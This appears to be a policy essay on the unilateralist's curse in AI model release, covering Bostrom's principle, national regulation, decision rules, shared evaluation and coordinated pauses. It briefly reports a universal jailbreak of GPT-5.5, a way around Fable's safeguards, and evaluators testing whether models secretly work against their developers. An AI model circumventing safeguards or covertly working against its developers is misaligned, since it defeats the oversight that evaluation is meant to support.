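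Outsiders may lack information they need, and giving it to them may be dangerous. In an example from a 2013 paper by Bostrom and colleagues, a few experts know how to make HIV spread through the air and are considering whether to publish. They cannot ask the public without giving away the method. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the experts imagine the public knew the method, and then ask whether a majority would want it released in the real world, where few people know it. The problem is smaller with model weights, because a developer can tell outsiders what a model can do, and let some of them test it, without giving anyone a copy. Some details, such as working attack programs, would still have to stay private.

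A wide vote also needs representative voters. The 270 signatories of the July letter include many firms that build on open models or sell services for them, and these firms mainly benefit from such models. Patients of a hospital that criminals might attack with an open model are also affected, but they have no similar organisation to sign for them.

There is also an argument for limiting the vote to those who agree to abide by the result. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that could each carry out a geoengineering project. Four agree to abide by a majority vote, while the fifth wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Letting the fifth vote seems unfair, because the other four are giving up some of their freedom to decide and it is not. Excluding it might also encourage it to accept the rules.

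With open weights, however, excluding a defiant developer from future votes does not stop it from publishing. The threat of exclusion deters a developer only if it values its vote on other companies' releases more than its freedom over its own. Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should vote. For an irreversible release, the strongest case is for including competent outsiders, who have less to gain from the result and can correct for the lack of pessimists among developers. A developer imagining the vote on its own can include these outsiders as easily as its rivals.

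### Galileo, Ellsberg and the historical record

The best-known objection to the principle is that it would have stopped people who turned out to be right. The 2013 paper acknowledges that the principle could be seen to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the earth moves round the sun, which it calls "embarrassing for our argumentation". A note adds that Galileo may not have been in a unilateralist situation, since it is unclear that many others could have done what he did.

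The 2016 version drops Galileo but keeps Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. Most of his colleagues with access to the documents presumably thought a leak would do more harm than good. If he had imagined a vote among them, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues reply that a wider vote, including the American public, might have approved.

They also admit that if they "backtest" the principle on history, it is not at all clear that following it would have done more good than harm. They suggest that successful acts of defiance may be more memorable than failures, or that people in the past may have been so deferential to authority that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. The 2013 paper adds that humanity may have been lucky, because many separate gambles on new knowledge could in effect have been a single bet on science that happened to pay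 off.

If the good record was luck, people should adopt the principle now. But if the curse was offsetting too much deference, and that deference persists, adopting the principle would make things worse. The 2013 paper compares this to putting a smart new boot on one foot while keeping an old moccasin on the other.

In *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a 2020 forum post, David Hornbein argues that people still defer to others. They conform to their group, stay loyal to friends, and fear punishment or the loss of funding, and finding better ways of doing things is hard in any case. He says a general principle of conformity would be "just one more source of drag". His examples of people who acted unilaterally include Ignaz Semmelweis, Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and Stanislav Petrov. He thinks that people who want others to hold back should argue from specific harms. In fields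 such as weapons technology, he says, those harms are widely understood, and well-meaning individuals are at most a minor part of the problem.

His examples support him less well when the step is an irreversible release. The principle did not apply to Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, or Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery, because they and their opponents wanted different things. Semmelweis wanted doctors to wash their hands, which they could have stopped doing if it had not worked. Petrov, a Soviet officer, decided in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm, and he defied procedure to avoid contributing to something that nobody could have undone.

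Ellsberg is the harder case because a leak is also irreversible, but the worst that could have followed from it was limited. If 96% of the steps that people take alone gain 1 and the other 4% lose 100, the average step loses about 3, yet there is a 44% chance that the first twenty all succeed. A good record is therefore weak evidence about steps that carry a small risk of an enormous loss. A commenter on Hornbein's post similarly writes that unilateral action can be good "until it suddenly isn't". Another replies that people in every age could have said the same about their own technology. That is a fair warning against invoking the principle for every new model, but it does not help a developer whose own tests show a dangerous skill.

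The argument about excessive deference also applies more to AI developers' employees than to the developers themselves. Developers have strong commercial reasons to release models, so there is no obvious excess of caution for the curse to offset. Employees who want to warn the public about an unreleased model are in a position more like Ellsberg's, and may face the pressures Hornbein describes. The case for deference is therefore much more persuasive for publishing weights than for disclosing a danger.

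The 2013 paper also raises the objection that the principle could strengthen groups that are already powerful. If a few closed developers deferred to one another, the most capable systems would remain in their hands. eWeek reports that in August Zuckerberg called it "inherently problematic" to believe that AI can be safe only if very few people control it. Meta benefits from this argument, but the objection still applies fully to AI. It supports giving outsiders a vote rather than letting developers ignore everyone else's judgment.

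### When the objector is wrong

The principle applies equally to people who block a step. Davis (2020), in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, considers a blog post that reviewers check for dangerous information before publication. If any one reviewer can stop the post, an over-anxious reviewer can do so by mistake, just as an over-confident author can publish by mistake. Davis suspects that some people cite the curse to justify censorship that really protects an interest group. A commenter replies that the reviewers could take a vote. Davis suggests that readers' votes after publication can be an adequate check if they do enough to prevent the harm. However, readers' votes cannot recall model weights that have been released.

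At present no developer can stop another from publishing, so mistaken blocking is a smaller problem in AI than mistaken release. It would become a larger one if an agreement gave every participant a veto. A mistaken refusal is also easier to correct, because the developer can publish later, though the delay does some harm. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this harm and points out that withholding a model delays only people who have no other route to a similar capability. If attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, restriction gives the attackers an advantage. Commey does not conclude that release is better, because opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses can make restriction the better choice. The four policies he compares range from controlled access to almost unrestricted publication, and each is best under some conditions. A developer that defers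 to a cautious majority should therefore consider whom withholding would delay.

### Where institutions already do the work

Armstrong accepts the argument for the principle but thinks people seldom need it, because institutions usually keep the curse under control. He thinks most cities could afford to start cooling the planet, yet it seems very unlikely that any will do so over the objections of the rest of the world. He mentions an argument in the tradition of the statesman Edmund Burke, that institutions and customs embody a collective wisdom about dangers, though he thinks it is enough to observe that they adapt to past problems. Some institutions make use of individual error. A market, for example, needs entrepreneurs who pursue ideas that most people consider worthless, because society benefits from the few who succeed even though most fail.

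Armstrong makes exceptions for rare disasters, weak regulation and new technology. Researchers who made flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities. Those checks had developed for ordinary research, not for viruses that could escape and cause a pandemic. In the 1920s, governments were not equipped to regulate pollution, so nothing stopped the designers of leaded petrol when their product turned out to be disastrous. In 2016 Armstrong thought that future AI would fall under all three exceptions, though the AI of the time did not.

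That description fits the frontier models of 2026 fairly well. Government review of new models in the United States is voluntary, and there is little experience of the worst outcomes. Armstrong's advice about company size fits 2026 less well. He thought large technology companies should take the curse seriously, because a harmful product that millions already like is hard to regulate away, and that small companies had less need to. This holds for a service that a regulator can shut down, but not for open weights. Weights released by a small company are as hard to recall as those released by a large one, and a small company has fewer employees who might object before it publishes.

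## When countries differ: the most permissive jurisdiction

A developer that obeys its country's law leaves the decision to that country's legislators and regulators. This can remove the unilateralist's curse within the country, because one authority decides for every developer there. But an AI model can cause harm across borders. Bostrom and colleagues point out that where no international law covers a step, deferring to national laws "would merely create a new unilateralist situation between nations". The nation that judges the step most favourably is most likely to allow it.

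Permission alone does no harm, because a developer also has to want to go ahead. The curse is therefore weaker between countries than between developers, as long as developers don't relocate. The developers in the opening section's table come from three countries (the United States, China and France). Suppose each country has two developers, and that all regulators and developers make independent errors of the usual size.

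With V* = −1, a given regulator wrongly approves the step 16% of the time, and at least one of a country's two developers wants to take it 29% of the time. Both happen in a given country about 4.6% of the time, so the chance that the step is taken in at least one of the three countries is 13%. If developers can move freely between countries, the step is taken whenever any of the three regulators approves it (40%) and any of the six developers wants to take it (65%), which raises the chance to 26%. The table also covers other arrangements and the results for a beneficial step.

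| Arrangement | Harmful step (V* = −1) goes ahead | Good step (V* = +1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| No country can stop it | 65% | over 99.9% |
| One regulator decides for all three countries | 10% | 84% |
| Three regulators, developers stay put | 13% | 99.4% |
| Three regulators, developers can move | 26% | 99.6% |
| One country cannot stop it, developers stay put | 36% | 99.9% |
| One country cannot stop it, developers can move | 65% | over 99.9% |

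If developers can move and one country has no power to stop them, the other two regulators might as well not exist.

### The loosest country and the largest market

Suppose that countries A and B forbid the publication of a model that is good at writing attack programs, and country C allows it. A developer in C uploads the weights, and criminals in A download them and use the model to attack a hospital there. Country A can punish companies that host the file or build products on it, but those penalties don't reach the attackers. C's decision has made the model available in A, although no developer in A broke the law.

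A developer that sells access through an interface needs customers, which gives a strict country some power over foreign companies. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer makes a profit of 100 worldwide, 30 of it in a large market that requires stronger safeguards. Adding the safeguards everywhere would cost 10, running a separate version for that market would cost 15, and leaving the market would cost 30. The cheapest option is to add the safeguards everywhere, so the strict country's rule also protects people in countries that never adopted it.

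If the strict country demanded that the developer withdraw the model worldwide, the developer would lose all 100 by obeying, so it would leave that country's market and keep 70. A country can therefore more easily use its market to get better safeguards than to stop a model altogether.

A government has more power over a company on its own territory, as the American order of June 2026 showed. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first major use of export-control law on AI models themselves instead of chips. The order barred only foreign nationals, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes, but Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for Americans too, to be sure of complying. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026),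 advises developers to consider whether they need controls for checking users' nationality. A company with such controls could keep serving Americans, so a similar order might affect fewer people.

According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), the government acted after a partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic was defending its product, but if it was right, the order took one company's model off the market while the capability remained available elsewhere.

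### Who could stop a model at the end of 2026

A national rule can remove the unilateralist's curse among a country's developers only if someone has the power to enforce a refusal. The table compares the main authorities only on whether they have this power.

| Authority | Training | Internal use | Release | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, under the AI Act | No | Doubtful | Yes, in the EU | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
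| US Commerce Department, under export controls | Not directly | Foreign nationals only | Foreign nationals only | Used on 12 June, lifted on 30 June |
| US Commerce Secretary, under the FRONTIER Act | Yes, in an emergency | Yes, in an emergency | Yes, in an emergency | Proposed |
| White House, under the accord | No | No | No | Voluntary |
| California and New York | No | No | No | California's law in force; New York's from 1 January 2027 |
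| UK AI Security Institute | No | No | No | Tests by agreement |
| Chinese regulators, under the generative AI rules | No | No | Public services in China | In force since August 2023 |

The European Union has the clearest standing power over the release of AI models. The AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Commission can ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does not apply to research and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission cannot use it to halt a training run. It is debatable whether the Act covers a powerful model that a company uses only internally.

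In the United States, the White House accord is voluntary. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) suggests that such commitments can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

The proposed FRONTIER Act would go much further. According to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding. The bill covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in property damage, according to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*.

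Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that by the end of November Trahan was rewriting it and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Bills lapse when a new Congress sits in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under a Republican president.

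Crowell & Moring also describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Mowshowitz points out in *AI #179 Part 2* that it would apply only to models that companies host, since nobody can switch off weights that others have downloaded. The bill would therefore impose duties only on releases that a developer can still take back.

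California's law and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but neither state can order a developer to stop. Mowshowitz describes the FRONTIER Act as essentially a federal version of the two laws that adds an emergency shutdown.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models that developers agree to submit, but has no power to block them. China's rules require many public AI services to pass a security assessment before they open, and regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules. Companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China are exempt. It is less clear how the rules treat a Chinese company that uploads weights for the whole world, though Moonshot AI and others have been able to publish theirs. Chinese officials can also put informal pressure on a company.

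None of the laws in force explicitly gives a regulator the power to stop a training run, so a developer does not yet need to look for a country with looser rules on training.

### What keeps a developer from moving

If a country began stopping training runs, a developer that wanted to escape would need chips, electricity, staff and customers elsewhere. Most of the best AI chips are American designs, and the United States decides where companies may export them. Chinese developers got around these restrictions by renting computing power on restricted chips in overseas data centres, until the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November to address the loophole. A week later the department added seven Southeast Asian firms to its trade blacklist, including Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company accused of helping restricted chips reach China.

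The Chinese companies were avoiding another country's restrictions, not a safety law at home. Still, the episode shows that a developer can move its computing without moving its headquarters, and that a government controlling the supply of chips can still restrict it abroad. Enforcement has been uneven. Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 American chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, Lau and colleagues report, though none had shipped by then. Nvidia says it has since halted its H200 shipments to China.

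Electricity is also a limit, and local politics can tighten it. In November 2026 American voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres. Such measures might push construction to other states or countries, whatever their governments' views on catastrophic risk. New data centres and their power supply take a long time to build, so a developer could not escape a sudden order by building elsewhere.

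Staff would have to move too, or work for the company from abroad. The June order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so an American company with a large foreign laboratory could lose more from a similar order.

These constraints limit training much more than publication. A developer that already has a model can upload its weights from almost anywhere, without a data centre, paying customers or an American licence to export chips to a new country. Export controls could make the upload illegal but could not reverse it.

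### What developers have done so far

There is no well-documented case of a frontier developer moving its headquarters or its training to escape a safety law. This is weak evidence of what developers would do, because no safety law has yet stopped a training run.

Examples of withheld products are easier to find. Besides Anthropic's shutdown in June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, although the White House had only requested it. OpenAI said it did not think such a process should be the long-term default, according to Gold. A government can therefore influence a release without a statute if the company depends on its goodwill. By the time Commerce lifted the controls on Anthropic, the company had also agreed to work with the government on releases of future models, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*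 (2026).

In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would not release its next image-capable Llama models in the European Union, because it found European regulation unpredictable. The licence for those models later excluded companies and individuals based in the EU, but anyone elsewhere could download the weights and pass them on. Europe's rules limited who could lawfully use the models but did not stop Meta from releasing them elsewhere.

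American states may face similar withdrawals. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, warned in December that some services might leave states where compliance becomes too difficult (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This was a prediction, and his members would benefit from lighter rules.

Strict states have also come under federal pressure. In February the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado rewrote its AI law before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's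 *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This doesn't prove that the pressure caused either outcome, but both favoured the looser position.

### Whether strict rules help less careful rivals

The usual objection to a strict national rule is that it stops the careful developers and leaves the decision to careless ones elsewhere. Suppose a careful developer's release would carry a 5% risk of catastrophe, and a rival in a country with looser rules would release a similar model with a 10% risk. If the careful release would satisfy the demand and keep the rival out, a ban on it reduces the total risk only if the rival is less than 50% likely to step in. If the rival would release its model in any case, the ban cuts the total risk from 14.5% to 10%.

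The objection therefore holds only if the careful developer's release would prevent or soften the rival's. Open-weight releases don't fit this condition well. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro even though Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already selling strong closed models. If ChinaTalk is right that Chinese developers learn from American models, American restraint would slow them too. The objection is stronger for influence over standards, since a country whose companies have fallen behind may have less to offer in a negotiation.

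### One rule and one mistake

A single rule for all countries would remove the most permissive jurisdiction, but also the chance for other countries to correct a regulator's mistake. In the table, one regulator for all three countries wrongly blocks a good step 16% of the time. Three separate regulators, with developers who stay put, lose a good step less than 1% of the time and allow harmful steps only slightly more often. If good and harmful steps are equally common, the separate regulators do better, but once developers can move, the two arrangements do about equally well. Regulators who rely on the same tests and advisers would share errors, so three of them would behave more like one.

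The June order shows how a mistake could spread. Anthropic thought that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt all new releases of frontier models. The company does want the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

A uniform rule can also fail by being too lax. Mowshowitz, who had not yet studied the FRONTIER Act in detail, read it as giving enforcement to an Under Secretary of Commerce. On his reading, if that person had no interest in enforcing it, nobody else could, because the bill would permanently override state law. The original Section 9(b) would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November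 Trahan's office instead proposed a "floor" that would preserve more protective state laws.

The Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, who wrote the failed bill, calls the states "laboratories of democracy". He objects to a proposed three-year freeze on state AI rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI", Keith reports. His argument works well for rules on reporting or on services that a company can change, since one state's mistake stays mostly within that state and others can learn from it. But a state that allows a dangerous open-weight release exposes every other state to it, so a common minimum matters more than variety for such releases. An American minimum would still not bind a developer in Beijing or Paris.

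## Shared evaluation and joint decisions

Where no single law covers every developer, they can still share evidence or agree to decide together. Sharing evidence can make each developer's estimate more accurate, but each remains free to act on its own estimate. In a joint decision, they give up that freedom, and the result depends on how they combine their judgments.

### Comparing decision rules

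Suppose five developers are considering a step, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, as in the basic model. The table shows how often the step goes ahead under six rules. Under the pooled-average rule, the developers go ahead if the mean of their five estimates is above zero.

| Rule | Harmful step (V* = −1) | Good step (V* = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may act | 58% | almost 100% |
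| Any two together may act | 18% | 99.7% |
| A majority must agree | 3.1% | 97% |
| The pooled average must be positive | 1.3% | 99% |
| Four of the five must agree | 0.3% | 82% |
| All must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

If all developers must agree, the group takes almost no harmful steps, but a single pessimist can block a good step, and this happens 58% of the time. If good and harmful steps are equally common, requiring agreement and letting any one developer act each give the right result about 71% of the time. One developer deciding for everybody would be right 84% of the time, a majority vote 97%, and the average of all their estimates 99%.

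Giving every member a veto therefore blocks many good steps along with harmful ones. It does better than a majority vote only if harmful steps outnumber good ones by more than about 18 to 1. A group that wants more caution than a majority vote provides can require four votes out of five, which still allows most good steps.

Averaging the developers' estimates works better than majority voting because it takes account of how strongly each developer favours or opposes the step, but it is easier to manipulate. If one developer reports an estimate that is five typical errors too high, the average rises by one typical error, and a step with V* = −1 goes ahead half the time. Under majority voting, a developer that always votes yes raises the chance of that mistake only from 3% to 12%. Companies with money at stake would probably do better to vote.

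Neither pooling estimates nor taking a majority vote removes an error that everyone shares. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the pooled average wrongly approves the harmful step about 10% of the time, and a majority vote does so 11% of the time.

Sharing evidence can work as well as a joint decision, but only if everyone uses the evidence the same way. If all five developers exchange estimates and each acts on the average, they all make the same choice and the chance of a mistake is 1.3%. If one of them acts on its own estimate instead, the chance rises to about 16%.

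### What developers and governments share now

None of the existing arrangements shares the decision to train or release a model.

| Arrangement | What it shares | Who still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Tests by British and American government institutes | Evidence, between one company and a government | The company |
| Frontier Model Forum | Some evidence, between companies | Each company |
| OpenAI–Anthropic cross-evaluation, 2025 | Evidence about models already on sale | Each company |
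| Embedded evaluators | Evidence, as far as the contracts allow | The company |
| White House accord | Methods, at meetings on standards | Each company |
| US–China dialogue | Planned exchanges of testing methods and incident warnings | Each government, within its own laws |

Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models under voluntary agreements. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the company was among the first to sign agreements with both institutes. An institute that tests several companies' models can compare them, but a developer can't compare its own models with its rivals' unreleased ones.

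The tests of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 showed the limits of this arrangement. AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round a model's safeguards on almost any request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not run the tests needed to check the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

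The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but the Forum does not vote on releases.

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results on 27 August. Each relaxed some of its safeguards for the tests. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 at least as well aligned as its own models overall, but saw worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that Claude 4 models were good at prioritising instructions correctly and weaker at resisting jailbreaks.

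An exchange like this can expose mistakes that a company's own tests miss, so it reduces correlated errors. But these results came too late to affect the release of the models tested, which did not include OpenAI's next model, GPT-5. Soon afterwards, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access in a dispute over terms of use. Both companies say this was unrelated to the evaluation, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*.

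### Evaluators inside the companies

In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed a first step of placing independent evaluators inside the companies, with employee-like access to internal systems, training and safety practices. Anthropic committed to this step, and Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match it.

The companies then had to agree terms with the evaluators. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators published, according to people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic told Reuters that this did not describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right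 to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators had argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

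OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI may ask to remove confidential evidence from reports |
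| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by reward) | Narrower than the broad survey that METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. These terms give outsiders more information than a company's own summary would. But Mowshowitz points out that the evaluators lack employee-level access, cannot read the company's internal messages, and can speak to only some of the staff. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but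 thinks they fall well short of Altman's pledge.

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whatever the reason, employees who fear for their jobs may tell evaluators less.

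Better access alone would not make the tests reliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results apply outside the test setting.

### The accord and the talks with China

The one-page White House accord of 29 September commits its signatories to internal controls on their models and regular meetings on standards, in addition to the auditor, monitoring team and board committee. According to Kumari's *US AI accord*, it does not provide for a common auditor or testing method. OpenAI presents its November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord.

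A company that chooses its own evaluator can choose a lenient one. Suppose five equally accurate evaluators judge a model with V* = −1, and their errors are independent. The model passes 58% of the time if the company can pick whichever evaluator approves it, but 16% of the time if somebody else assigns the evaluator. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has proposed legal rules under which evaluators would have no financial ties to the developer, and a rating and assignment system would prevent developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator.

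The American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. China's commerce ministry said a first dialogue took place during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides also expected to share good practices for testing models before release, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

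Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese account of the meeting also included a promise of more cooperation on AI. Neither commitment affects which models a company may train or publish.

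Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the channel can be useful, each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on when to notify each other.

### Proposals to share the decision

In late July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown now.

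Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Its signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, as well as about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff, based on a rough count against LinkedIn figures. The letter shows that senior people at rival companies want a joint mechanism, but signing did not require them to agree on who would control it or when it would apply.

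According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Amodei's September essay proposes embedded evaluators, then coordination among companies in the United States and other democracies, and eventually some international coordination that includes China. Demis Hassabis joined Altman and Musk in supporting it. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

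A related idea is a pause that each company joins only if the others do. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". Such a pause would need several well-funded companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

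This arrangement spares each company the disadvantage of stopping alone, but it lets any one of them veto the pause. If a joint pause has a true value of +1 and each of five companies judges it independently, all five will agree to it only 42% of the time. If a majority could start a pause that bound everyone, it would happen 97% of the time. Requiring unanimous consent therefore makes a group cautious about releasing a model, but it also makes the group less likely to pause when it should.

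Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a more detailed scheme, which Felstead describes, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. Work resumes when somebody has investigated the danger and the developers have met agreed safety conditions.

Under this scheme, one bad result can stop every company, so false alarms matter. If each of five companies has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm in a round of tests, the chance of at least one is about 23%. The scheme is therefore practical only if the investigation is quick and can overturn the first result.

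Other proposals would set a limit on capability in advance. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* quotes its two conditions for lifting the ban: "broad scientific consensus" that development could be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories. The conditions would give scientists and the public a say, which developers' own agreements do not, but the statement does not name a body to judge whether either condition has been met.

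*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the amount of computation used in training and track AI chips to check compliance. Computation is easier to measure than capability, but developers can improve their models without using more computation.

### The recombinant-DNA moratorium

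The usual historical model for such a pause is the moratorium on recombinant-DNA research. It began in July 1974, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, including those that could spread antibiotic resistance or put genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. The Asilomar conference ended the pause seven months later. Its participants, about 140 people and most of them biologists, agreed that most of the work could resume with safeguards matched to its danger, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait.

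The decision was fully shared, because people who could have done the experiments alone agreed not to until they had met. The fears turned out to be largely exaggerated, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) relaxed its rules within a few years. But if the decision was a mistake, it delayed the work by months and could be reversed.

Several conditions made agreement easier for molecular biologists than it would be for AI companies. The biologists were a small profession who published their results and had few products to sell. Many American researchers depended on NIH grants, so they had to follow the guidelines the NIH issued in 1976, but private companies could choose whether to follow them. Frontier AI developers are private companies and have no common funder that could impose conditions.

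It also mattered that the appeal came from Berg's group, who were proposing to stop their own experiments. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to pause large training runs for six months and attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but Felstead notes that no company paused. The July 2026 letter came from people inside the companies, much as Berg's came from researchers in the field, but its signatories did not promise to stop anything.

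### Competition law and the charge of forming a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harm, but they condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to limit output. Felstead warns that a court might condemn a joint pause outright, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

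Safety may not be a defence under antitrust law. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might take a more generous view of catastrophic risk, but companies would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out. Even joint testing and information sharing may suffer, since fear of antitrust scrutiny can deter useful cooperation, as Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*.

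The legal risk of a pause depends on how companies arrange it. If each company decides to pause on its own, there is no agreement to challenge. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend than a formal agreement between the companies, though one company's failed test still limits another's output. A formal agreement carries the greatest risk because the commitments, notification and penalties for cheating that would keep companies to a pause are also evidence that rivals have made an agreement.

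Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss joint limits (Miller 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Existing joint-research laws offer only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could publish guidance on what they would allow, but it would not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at set thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. He opposes a general exemption for AI companies.

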